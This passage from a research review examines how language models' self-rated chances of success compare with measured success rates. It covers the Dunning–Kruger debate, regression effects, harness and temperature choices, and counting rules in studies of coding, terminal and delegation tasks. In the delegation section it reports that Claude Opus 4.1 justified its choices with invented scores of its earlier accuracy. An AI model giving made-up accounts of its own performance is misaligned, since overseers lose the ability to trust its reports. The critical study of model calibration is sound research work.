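A reliability of 0.6 is realistic. Leising and colleagues combined three short intelligence tests, in which people joined numbered circles in order, found the odd figure out, and picked real words from invented ones. The combined score had an internal consistency, one estimate of reliability, of 0.60. They took this as a sign that the tests covered a broad domain. In earlier studies, scores were more stable when people retook each test, with retest reliabilities from 0.66 to 0.87. Whether skill specific to one test counts as noise depends on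 what a self-rating refers to. For example, an unusual talent for joining circles is noise if the rating refers to general intelligence, but it is part of what the test should measure if the rating refers to joining circles.

A narrow test can make an accurate self-rating look inflated, even if the test is reliable. Dufner and colleagues note that criterion-discrepancy measures usually cover a single, narrow ability, because few abilities have objective tests, though the over-claiming technique avoids ability tests by asking people how well they know things that don't exist. Suppose a model solves 80% of Python tasks and 40% of Prolog tasks, and estimates that it can solve 60% of programming tasks. That is right for an equal mix of the two, but a researcher who tests only Prolog will find the rating inflated by 20 points, however many Prolog tasks she uses.

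### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

The best-known claim about inflated self-ratings is that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested people on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves around the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argue that the skills needed to write a grammatical sentence are largely the skills needed to notice an ungrammatical one, so people who lack them make mistakes and don't see them.

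Critics reply that the regression effect, together with a general tendency to rate oneself highly, produces the same pattern. Suppose everyone in the example above rates themselves 5 points above their true score. People who scored 30 then rate themselves at 43 on average, 13 points above their score, while people who scored 70 rate themselves at 67, 3 points below. The result is large overestimates at the bottom and small underestimates at the top, even though everyone has the same insight into their own skill.

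Regression to the mean can't fully explain the overestimation Kruger and Dunning found. Even if their test measured only luck, the bottom quarter's expected true standing would be about the 50th percentile, and they placed themselves above that. If the test's reliability were 0.6, their expected true standing would be about the 27th percentile, which explains about 15 points of the 50-point gap between their scores and their self-ratings. To explain the rest, critics have to assume that people in general overrate themselves considerably. Kruger and Dunning also found that training people in logic helped them recognise how badly they had done, as the double-burden account predicts.

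Unskilled people can overrate themselves the most even when they are no worse than others at judging their own ability. Ames and Kammrath studied how well people judged social situations and read other people's minds. The worst performers greatly overrated themselves, yet performance did not predict self-ratings. If everyone rates themselves at about 70 whatever their skill, those who score 30 rate themselves about 40 points too high, and those who score 70 are about right. The high scorers have no more self-knowledge than the low scorers, because their scores just happen to match the rating everyone gives.

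A declining gap is therefore weak evidence for the double burden. Better evidence would be a finding that unskilled people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which is a difference in discrimination rather than in average confidence.

### The effect in code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) looks for the same pattern in six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and smaller models such as Mistral 7B and Phi-3. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with 90 to 1,000 questions for each. To measure absolute confidence, they had the model give a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. To measure relative confidence, they showed it two questions and had it choose the one it was more confident of answering. They turned these choices into a score for each question with Elo, which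 rates chess players from wins and losses, and with a similar system, TrueSkill, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

They defined overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy and compared it across models and programming languages. Mistral and Phi-3 were more confident than their accuracy justified, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Within models, overconfidence was higher in languages where accuracy was low, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, models tended to be well calibrated or underconfident.

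Using the same accuracy score to sort the languages and to calculate the gap produces the regression effect, but luck probably plays a small part for most of these languages. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most about 1.6 percentage points. If accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability would be about 0.98. With Ceylon's 90 questions, the standard error could reach 5.3 points, which would lower the reliability to about 0.78. Ceylon's apparent overconfidence is therefore less certain than COBOL's, which is based on 1,000 questions.

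A more serious problem for the interpretation is that a model that rates itself about the same in every language would also produce this pattern. Users should know about such poor calibration, but it would not show that being weak in a language makes a model worse at judging itself.

For relative confidence, comparing models can almost automatically make weaker ones look overconfident and stronger ones underconfident. In ordinary Elo, whatever one question gains the other loses, so the average strength stays fixed however good the model is. Suppose the strengths run from 800 to 1,200, with an average of 1,000. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they average 0.5. A model with 40% accuracy then appears overconfident by 10 percentage points, and one with 90% accuracy appears underconfident by 40. This happens because the pairwise choices show which questions a model is more confident about but don't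 estimate how many it will get right.

The paper's correlations don't settle the matter either. If overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, the correlation between them should be negative, but the paper reports a positive correlation of 0.775 across languages. The tables label the overestimate "AC - RC", apparently absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which doesn't include accuracy. According to the accompanying text, overestimation is greater for better-performing models and languages, the opposite of the paper's main claim. The paper also reports the same coefficients and p-values for the six models as for the 37 languages, probably because someone copied the rows by mistake. A p-value of 0.00000002 is about right for a correlation of 0.775 across 37 languages, but across six models the p-value would be closer to 0.1.

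The paper also relates perceived performance to each programming language's popularity on GitHub and in two other rankings. This analysis can't show where models overrate themselves, because it uses confidence alone rather than the gap between confidence and accuracy. With that gap, it could have been the cleanest test in the study, because popularity doesn't depend on the test scores used to calculate the gap. The researchers acknowledge that the apparent Dunning–Kruger effect may be purely statistical. Their plots are consistent with a narrower finding, that the models' confidence follows their accuracy too weakly.

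### What carries over to models

Luck is much easier to remove from a model's score than from a person's. A person who takes the same test a hundred times gets tired and remembers the answers, while a tester can restart a model each time with no memory of the previous run. If one test has a reliability of 0.6, the average of k tests of the same kind has a reliability of

0.6k / (1 + 0.6(k − 1)).

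Ten tests give a reliability of about 0.94, and 100 give about 0.99. For a test-taker who scores 30 in a group averaging 50, the illusory inflation falls from 8 points with one test to about 1.3 with ten and about 0.1 with 100.

The extra tests need new questions. Running a model a thousand times on the same 100 questions gives its success rate on those questions very precisely, but the questions may still be unusually hard. This is a problem if the self-rating was about Prolog in general, but not if it was about those 100 questions. A researcher with a large question bank can split it at random, use one half to sort models or languages by accuracy, and compute the gap on the other half, so that luck in the first half doesn't enter the gap.

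The formula for expected true scores also needs a group average, and the choice of group is more natural for people than for models. A psychologist can sample students from a university, but six models chosen by a researcher are not a sample of any particular population, and their average changes when she swaps one for another. With enough fresh questions, the choice of group hardly matters, because the expected true score stays close to the observed score whatever the average is.

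Some explanations for why people overrate themselves apply poorly to language models. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* points out that people may have little incentive to assess themselves accurately, and that this doesn't apply directly to a model. The measurement problems carry over more easily because they come from the arithmetic and the choice of test. For example, ten thousand Prolog questions will measure a model's Prolog ability very reliably, but if Prolog is its weakest language, its rating of its general programming ability will still look inflated.

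## Studies that compare models' self-ratings with their success rates

Researchers who compare language models' self-ratings with their success rates nearly always find that the self-ratings are higher. How much of this gap is error in the self-ratings depends on whether the success rate measures what the researchers asked the model to estimate.

### Forecasts made before an attempt

In their Python experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 exercises from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each exercise in "a single attempt" and compared these estimates with the share of exercises it solved. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Among the Claude models the gap shrank steadily as general capability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

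Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve an exercise before rating its chances. They also kept it off when the model later wrote the code, where that reason doesn't apply, and the rating question didn't mention this. If a model rated its chances of solving the exercises with reasoning on, and would have solved more of them that way, part of the gap between its ratings and its success rate exists because the two refer to different conditions.

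The mismatch can't explain the whole result, because the Llama models have no reasoning mode to switch off and they also overrated themselves. In the work-contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues told the models that they would get "a single generation with no chain-of-thought", meaning no written working before the answer, and the forecasts were still too high. Models also overrated themselves on longer tasks with reasoning switched on.

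Barkan and colleagues also warned in the rating prompt that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", because they wanted careful estimates without telling the models to avoid overconfidence. The prompt for writing the code had no such warning. If the warning affected the ratings, it probably lowered them, so a neutral question might have produced larger gaps.

A prompt can specify the conditions more fully in a few words. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), researchers asked a model for its chance of answering a maths problem in one direct attempt, "with no tools, no self-correction, and no collaboration". A model that then overrates itself can't be excused for expecting a calculator or a second try.

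Leaving the harness unspecified can account for most of the gap between a model's self-rating and its success rate. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on 100 tasks that a model completes by typing commands in a terminal. They averaged five ratings for each task and measured success over 32 attempts, so luck in a single run had little effect. GLM-5.2, a large open-weights model, rated itself at about 86% but succeeded on 72.8% of attempts, a gap of 13 points. The researchers had asked about "a terminal environment" without specifying the harness. When they ran GLM-5.2 in four harnesses, with three trials in each, its score ranged from 72.8% to 84.2%.

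| Criterion for GLM-5.2 | Success | Gap for a rating of 86% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, main experiment | 72.8% | +13 |
| One attempt, same harness, in the harness comparison | 79.7% | +6 |
| One attempt, best of the four harnesses | 84.2% | +2 |
| At least one success in 32 attempts | 92.0% | −6 |

The top two rows should be about equal, because Suvarna and colleagues name the same harness for both. The difference may be chance, since the comparison used only three trials. It may also be a labelling error, because the comparison lists exactly 72.8% under a different harness, OpenHands. The bottom row fits the question poorly, because few people would read "the probability that you will complete this task" as allowing 32 tries.

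The result is much firmer for the smaller models. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42.0% of attempts but rated itself 38 points higher, and its best score in any of the four harnesses was 43.1%. On one task involving a websocket with token authentication, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so allowing more attempts wouldn't make Qwen's forecast accurate.

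How researchers select tasks can also widen the gap between a model's self-ratings and its success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its ratings averaged 61.7%, and it settled 10.3% of the problems.

Selecting problems that a model rates highly tends to select the ones it overrates. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem, but rates half of them at 60% and half at 20%. Its mean rating is right, but if the researcher keeps only the problems rated at 50% or more, the mean rating exceeds the success rate by 20 points. A perfectly calibrated model would show no such gap, so the gap is evidence of poor calibration on the selected problems. It is weaker evidence that the model overrates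 itself on open problems in general.

The criterion is also loose, because work on an open problem has no natural stopping point. Khaitan and colleagues describe their results as outcomes of an exploratory campaign rather than success probabilities for a fixed budget. More computation might have settled some of the remaining problems, though the success rate would have to rise sixfold to match the forecast.

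### Contracts with a fixed success rate

For the work contracts, Barkan and colleagues chose exercises so that the criterion would be the same for every model. They used 271 Python exercises that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Across the experiment, half the contracts came from each group, so the expected success rate was 50%. Each trial had nine contracts, and the researchers ran all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable exercises. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built this set, so for those models they replaced any exercise where the model's result didn't match the exercise's group.

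This makes the models easy to compare, but it leaves out the 676 exercises that some models solved and others failed. On the full benchmark, a model's success rate could be anywhere from 24% (271 out of 1,140) to 83% (all but 193). Suppose a model solves 70% of the full benchmark and rates every exercise at 70%. The gap between its self-ratings and its success rate is zero on the benchmark and 20 points on the contracts. Its ratings don't distinguish easy exercises from hard ones, but it doesn't generally overrate itself.

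Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract, even though the conversation included the results of each earlier contract it had accepted: whether its code had passed and how much money it had made. Barkan and colleagues describe the models as overconfident despite failing half the time.

A model that declined contracts may have received feedback showing a higher success rate than its rate across all contracts, because it was not told whether it would have succeeded on the ones it declined. Suppose it could complete four of the first eight contracts, and it accepts those four and two others. Its feedback shows four successes in six attempts, or 67%. If it bases its forecast for the next contract on those six, it will forecast 67%, even though its success rate across all eight is 50%. Incomplete feedback could therefore account for some of the overestimate that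 remained, at least in the more selective models. Telling models the outcome of every contract, including the ones they declined, would remove this problem.

The experiment also produced two self-ratings per contract, a stated probability and a decision to accept or decline, and the two sometimes conflicted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, which is the ideal rate, so its choices no longer showed overconfidence. But its stated probabilities had fallen much less and were still too high on average.

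Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. For each model, they estimated the stated probability above which it accepts a contract. At that threshold, p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive to the model, so

p* × u(w + 1) + (1 − p*) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the model's profit so far and u(w) is how much it values that profit. The scale of u is arbitrary, so set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If a model with no profit yet accepts only above 60%, then 0.6 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, and u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as gaining one. Such a model will decline a contract it gives itself a 55% chance of completing, although accepting would be profitable on average. Its acceptance rate therefore depends on its caution as well as its self-rating.

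Nearly all of the models' decisions fitted a threshold of this kind. This supports using the stated probabilities as self-ratings, because they predict what the models do when a loss is possible.

### Ratings during and after the work

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues measured success on the same run that the model was rating. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported problem in an existing code project. Each model had 70 tool calls. After every call, it estimated the chance that it would fix the problem with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate when it submitted its work. The rating and the success rate therefore involved the same tools, reasoning settings and budget. All ten models were overconfident, including the four configurations that used reasoning. As the work went on, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident,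 and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

Barkan and colleagues told the models that they were being evaluated on the accuracy of their estimates rather than on success at the task, but also asked them to try their best. These instructions and the constant requests for estimates may have made the models perform worse than they do in ordinary use. This doesn't undermine the comparison between ratings and success rates, because each rating was about that particular run. But someone deciding whether to use a model would want to know its success rate in ordinary use, and the measured rate may be a poor guide to that.

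Kaddour and colleagues found larger gaps on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires longer code changes, averaging 107 lines across 4.1 files. A model wrote a fix for each task, and an agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Mean forecast after the work | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | +38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | +55 |
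| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | +34 |

With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on each success rate is roughly 8 to 9 points, so bad luck can't explain gaps this large.

These forecasts are self-ratings if the self is the underlying model, but not if it is the whole agent, including its instructions and tools. The agent that rated the fix used the same model as the agent that wrote it, but had different instructions and access. It could read files, search the code and look through the code's history, but Kaddour and colleagues didn't let it change anything or run the code, so that it couldn't look at test results. They also told it to review a "proposed patch" rather than asking whether its own work was correct.

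The difference in access matters most for forecasts made before the work, when the rating agent has to estimate what another agent will achieve by editing files and running commands that the rating agent can't run itself. Its forecast could be wrong because it misjudges the model's skill or because it misjudges how much those tools help. However, Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, and the 77-point gap between those forecasts and its success rate would remain large under any plausible choice of tools.

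Extra attempts and better tools no longer matter when a model forecasts whether a finished fix is correct, so another criterion could change only the marking. If SWE-bench tests sometimes reject correct fixes, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from marking errors. To remove the gaps entirely, 38 of GPT's 65 rejected fixes would have to be correct, 55 of Gemini's 78, and 34 of Claude's 73. These numbers would be higher if the tests also accepted some wrong fixes. Faulty marking would therefore have to affect about half of the rejected fixes or more to eliminate the gaps, although a lower error rate could still shrink them considerably.

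Correcting the success rate might not make the forecasts much more useful. Forecasts made after the work had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than chance. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed fixes were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful fixes were below 30%. These figures rely on the same tests, though, so grading errors could make the forecasts look worse at separating successful fixes from failed ones than they are.

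### A questionnaire and a test that every model passed

Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used a much broader self-rating. They gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire developed to measure people's confidence in coping with challenges. It has ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort", each rated from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"), so totals run from 10 to 40. Each model filled it in once without a task, and again after sets of three maths questions, three common-sense questions and three summaries.

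The models averaged 23.6, compared with 29.6 for people in earlier research. Grok 4 had the highest total, 31, in the condition without a task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18 in every condition. Every model answered all the maths and common-sense questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues conclude that self-assessment did not reliably reflect ability, because some models with low totals performed perfectly.

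The study could not have found inflation on those questions, because it compared self-ratings with a perfect score and no estimate of a success rate can exceed 100%. Suppose a model rates itself at 90% on maths problems, and its true success rate across a wide range of them is 60%. Its self-rating is 30 points too high, but if it gets all three easy questions right, it appears to underrate itself by 10 points. The results also can't show whether confident models perform better, because a correlation needs both quantities to vary and every model had the same score.

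Three correct answers are also weak evidence of near-perfect ability. A model with only a 37% chance on each question would get all three right about 5% of the time, if the questions were independent. More questions would reduce this uncertainty, but if they were so easy that models answered them all correctly, no model could rate itself above its success rate. A useful test would need problems hard enough that every model fails some.

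Even a better test would be narrower than the questionnaire. A maths score is relevant to whether a model can solve problems, but it has little to do with another item on the questionnaire, whether the model can "remain calm when facing difficulties". The lowest-rated statement was about getting what one wants when someone opposes it, and nearly every model gave it the minimum rating. The total combines all these answers, so no particular success rate corresponds to it. Grok 4's total of 31 is 70% of the way from the minimum to the maximum, but this does not mean Grok claimed it would solve 70% of any set of problems.

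Some of the variation between models appears to come from how they describe themselves. When given no task, Qwen3-30B gave every statement the minimum rating and wrote that "effort" didn't apply to it. Its total rose from 10 to 30 after the maths questions. Qwen3-4B's total fell from 29 to 19, although it had also answered the maths questions perfectly. Jackson and colleagues recognise that a model trained to deny human traits will rate itself lower for reasons unrelated to its ability.

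The models' scores differed only on the summaries, which were a coarse measure of ability. Each summary was marked right or wrong against a list of points the research team chose, so one omission could lower a model's score by 33 percentage points. Most of the errors were in summaries of a medical note. Grok 4 and GPT-4o, whose questionnaire totals after the summaries were 31 and 21, also missed details in at least one of the other texts. Three summaries per model are too few to tell whether models with high totals write poor summaries.

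Jackson and colleagues also asked the models whether they were sure of their questionnaire answers. When models revised their answers, their totals fell by 1.3 points on average, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had slightly overestimated themselves at first. But this compares one self-rating with another. A model could lower an accurate rating because the user seemed to doubt it, and the researchers acknowledge that such deference may explain the revisions.

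Jackson and colleagues suggest that the ratings would look different against a harder criterion. At the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini did best among the models tested and Grok scored below 5%, although Grok had ranked above Gemini on the questionnaire. This suggests that Grok's confidence could look excessive on sufficiently hard problems. However, the paper names the Olympiad models only by family, so the versions may differ from those that filled in the questionnaire. It is also unclear what score a questionnaire total of 31 would predict.

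### Choosing whether to answer or delegate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tests models' self-knowledge through their choices instead of asking them how good they are. The main experiment, the Delegate Game, first measures a model's accuracy on a set of questions. The model then sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 other questions. For each new question, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. A model that knows its limits should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the others.

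The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones, with multiple-choice and short-answer versions of each. Baseline accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice and from 9% to 42% on short answers. These scores are much better for testing self-ratings than the perfect scores in Jackson and colleagues' study, because models can overrate as well as underrate themselves.

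Ackerman mainly measured discrimination. After controlling for signs of difficulty such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between answering correctly at baseline and choosing to answer in the game was at most 0.3 for any model and question set. Many models did better than chance, but the effect was small and inconsistent. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team's accuracy to exceed both the model's own and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

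A choice in this game gives less information about a model's confidence than a stated probability would. The model should answer when its chance of being correct is higher than the teammate's. If it has a 45% chance of getting a question right, it should answer when the teammate is right 40% of the time, even though it will probably fail, and delegate when the teammate is right 70% of the time. The choice shows only whether the model's estimate of its own chance is above or below the teammate's accuracy, and only if the model is choosing sensibly.

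Some models were reluctant to delegate questions to a teammate even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. A high but uncertain opinion of their own ability wouldn't justify this, because they should expect such a teammate to do at least as well. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering themselves, GPT-5 most of all, while xAI's Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices with invented scores, claiming in one explanation to have answered 22% of the earlier questions correctly and in others 64%. A preference for answering may therefore come from training or confused reasoning rather than an inflated self-rating.

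Ackerman also calculated a bias score:

bias = F × t − D × (1 − t).

F is the share of questions that the model chose to answer after getting them wrong at baseline, and D is the share that it delegated after getting them right. A positive score is read as overconfidence, but a model that judges its own ability perfectly can also get one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, estimates that chance correctly, and has a teammate who is right half the time. Its best choice is to answer every question itself. If it does, F is 40%, D is zero, and the bias score is 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.20.

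Ackerman acknowledges that the score does not separate bias from calibration. For models whose answer probabilities are available, a second score compares the probability of the model's preferred answer with the teammate's accuracy. This solves the problem in the example, but it replaces measured success with another of the model's own estimates. Those probabilities predicted correctness only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75.

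The baseline also has weaknesses. For some models, Ackerman asked each multiple-choice question repeatedly and recorded the most common answer. A model might pick the right answer 45% of the time and each of the three wrong answers less often. The baseline would count that question as one the model gets right, although a single attempt would usually fail. Delegating the question to a teammate with 50% accuracy would be sensible, but the baseline would make the model look underconfident for doing so.

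Models also changed their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time on the questions they chose to answer in the game. A model that got a question wrong at baseline might therefore get it right in the game and still count as overconfident for having chosen to answer. Measuring success several times inside the game, including on questions the model wanted to delegate, would be a better way to judge its decisions.

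The baseline scores were often considerably lower than those published by the models' developers, because Ackerman didn't tune the prompts or add supporting software. Using the developers' scores would make a model that tends to answer look less overconfident. But the models also played the game without tuned prompts or supporting software, so the lower baseline is fairer for judging these choices.

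Yang and colleagues found that every model they tested chose to solve more problems itself than it got right on a single attempt. They consider this consistent with overestimation but note that one attempt is a noisy measure of whether a model can solve a problem. The share of problems a model keeps is also a poor substitute for its estimated success rate, as with the contracts.

### The comparisons side by side

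| Study | Self-rating | Criterion | Gap | Main threat to the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, Python exercises | Chance of success before one attempt | Share of 1,140 exercises solved without reasoning | Positive for every model | The question didn't mention that reasoning was off |
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Chance of success and decision to accept | 50%, fixed by selecting exercises | Stated chances too high for every model | The set omits exercises on which models differed |
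| Barkan and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Chance of success after every tool call | Outcome of the same run | Positive for every model | Tests may reject correct fixes |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Chance of success before a terminal task | Success rate over 32 attempts | +13 to +38 points | The question didn't specify the harness |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Chance of settling an open problem | Share settled during the campaign | +51 points | Selection by rating, and no fixed budget |
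| Kaddour and colleagues | Chance that a finished fix is correct | Share of 100 fixes that passed | +34 to +55 points | Tests may reject correct fixes |
| Jackson and colleagues | Questionnaire total from 10 to 40 | Three questions per kind of task | Can't be calculated | Perfect scores on two kinds of task, and no matching scale |
| Ackerman | Choice to answer or delegate | Correctness at baseline | No direct gap; choices tracked correctness weakly | Answers changed between baseline and game |

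## How repeated attempts, the moment of asking and training change the criterion

In Ackerman's delegation game, models changed their baseline answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. Some answers would change even with an identical prompt, because models sample their answers randomly. To judge whether a model can do a task, a researcher therefore has to decide how many answers to collect and how to count them, and that decision alone can make the same self-rating look inflated or modest.

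### One answer per question

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task. A single attempt scores it at either 0% or 100%, so the measurement is off by 30 or 70 points. If p is the chance of success and the researcher averages n independent attempts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 30%, that is about 20 points with five attempts, 8 with 32 and under 5 with 100.

The noise matters much less in an average over many questions, because lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the small open-weights model Qwen3-4B, before any training in self-assessment, delegated only one or two of 722 coding problems and solved 67.5% of them. Random variation in a single pass over 722 problems has a standard error of at most about 2 points, so it can't explain the 32-point difference between the share of problems the model chose to attempt and the share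 it solved. But one attempt per question is a poor way to judge individual decisions, because a model that is right to attempt a question may still fail it.

For some multiple-choice tests, a researcher can find a model's success rate without sampling. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, had models answer factual questions without reasoning and read off the probability each model gave to the correct option. That probability is the success rate at temperature 1, with no sampling error. This method doesn't work for a long proof or a coding job, because the model can reach a correct result by many routes.

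### How temperature changes the success rate

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, which can help or hurt. If a model gives candidate i the probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Two hypothetical questions each have three possible answers. On the first, the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 30%. On the second, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the wrong ones 50% and 20%.

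| Temperature | Success on question 1 | Success on question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 32% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 24% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A self-rating of 40% on the second question is 10 points too high at temperature 1 and 40 points too high near temperature 0. In longer answers, temperature affects the choice of every token, and an early error can make the rest of the answer wrong, so temperature's effect has to be measured.

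Researchers don't agree on a standard sampling setting. Yang and colleagues sampled solutions at temperature 1. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used temperature 0.3 and kept only the most likely candidates, which together held 75% of the probability. A model's success rate could differ between these settings, and a question such as "Can you solve this?" doesn't specify either one.

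*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* varied the temperature, and the overall score of Llama-3.1-8B stayed within its margin of error. But that score could stay the same even if the model's success rate changed, because it measures how well a model predicts its own behaviour across nine kinds of task, compared with a simple rule that ignores the individual question.

A model may also give the same wrong answer consistently. Yax and colleagues trained ten models to rate their chances of answering correctly, using the exact success rates as targets. On medical exam questions, the ratings of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more closely with how concentrated its answers were on one option (0.94) than with its actual success rate (0.81). It never rated its chances below 25%, the success rate of random guessing among four options, even on the many questions where it scored lower because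 it kept choosing the same wrong answer. If it chooses one wrong option 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, five attempts will usually produce the same answer five times, and the chance that even one is right is about 5%.

### Three ways to count successes

A researcher with k attempts at a task can count success in at least three ways. **Single-attempt success** is p, the chance that one attempt is correct. **Any-correct of k** is the chance that at least one attempt is correct:

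1 − (1 − p)^k.

**Majority-correct of k** is the chance that more than half of the attempts are correct:

Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over every j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of k. Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent.

For a task with p = 30%, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which leaves 83% for any-correct. Majority-correct needs three, four or five successes, which have chances of 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, or about 16% in total. Suppose the model rates itself at 60%.

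| Criterion | Success | Gap for a self-rating of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | +30 |
| Any correct of five | 83% | −23 |
| Majority correct of five | 16% | +44 |

The rating and the model are the same in every row. With more attempts, the two repeated-attempt criteria diverge further. At 25 attempts, any-correct is above 99.9% and majority-correct is about 2%. For a task with p above 50%, both rise towards 100% as attempts increase.

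The average single-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate any-correct or majority-correct for a whole benchmark. Suppose a model averages 30% because it has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Any-correct of five is then about 49%, because extra attempts don't help on the tasks it can't solve, and majority-correct is about 34%. The 60% self-rating is too high by all three criteria. Real benchmarks also contain tasks that a model has little or no chance of solving. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 72.8% of attempts in the terminal tests by Suvarna and colleagues. With that chance on every task, it would almost certainly have solved all of them at least once in 32 attempts, but it solved 92.0%.

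Success under any-correct also has a different practical value from success on a single attempt. Five attempts that include one correct answer help someone who can recognise it, for example by running a program's tests, but leave anyone else with conflicting answers.

### A counting rule that the model learns to predict

Yang and colleagues used these rules to train six open-weights models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to decide when to solve a question themselves and when to delegate it. Each model first answered every training question five times, and the results determined whether it was trained to predict "self-solve" or "delegate" for that question.

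Yang and colleagues set the label by the any-correct rule for mathematics and by the majority-correct rule for multiple-choice science. With about ten options per science question, a model guessing at random would get at least one of five answers right 41% of the time, but would get three or more right less than 1% of the time. They also shuffled the options on each attempt, so that a model would not look knowledgeable just because it favoured one position.

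The mathematics rule labels a question "self-solve" if any of five attempts succeeds, so a question that the model solves on only 20% of attempts still gets that label 67% of the time, as Yang and colleagues note. Their prompt tells the model to "decide whether you can answer the user's query" and doesn't mention five attempts. An untrained model that delegates such a question has chosen reasonably, since it would probably fail, but the label will usually mark that choice as a mistake. This is less of a problem for a trained model, because training rewards it for matching the labels and so teaches it what "can" means here.

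One of their results shows how much the rule affects the gap. After training, a policy built for Qwen3-1.7B chose to solve 78.5% of the mathematics questions. Yang and colleagues put the model's ability at 78.2%, apparently by the any-correct rule, since its single answers in another of their experiments were right only 60% of the time. The gap is close to zero if ability is 78.2% and about 18 points if it is 60%. The 60% figure is the relevant one for someone who will receive only one answer. Yang and colleagues recognise this, and in a further experiment they replaced the yes-or-no label with the share of the five answers that were correct, which estimates single-attempt success.

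They also tested how sensitive their training method is to the counting rule. Their main measure is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two choices. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of those choices that were right) with recall (the share of questions calling for that choice that received it). Because of the averaging, a model can't do well just by attempting everything on a test where most questions are solvable.

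When they varied the number of attempts but still required only one correct answer, Macro-F1 ranged from 0.78 to 0.82. When they kept five attempts and varied how many had to be correct, training worked at every threshold they tried, and requiring three gave a Macro-F1 of 0.83. They also trained models to predict at least one, at least three or all five correct answers, then scored each model against a single new answer per question. The results were again broadly similar.

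These results support the training method, but the criteria still aren't interchangeable. Macro-F1 measures how well a model's choices match a set of labels, and a model can match generous labels as well as strict ones. A question that a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would count as solvable 83% of the time if one correct answer in five attempts is enough, and 0.2% of the time if all five must be correct. Someone who reads "I can solve this" therefore needs to know which criterion it refers to.

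### When the averages match and the decisions don't

One model from Yang and colleagues was a version of Qwen3-4B trained on explanations written by a stronger model. It chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right.

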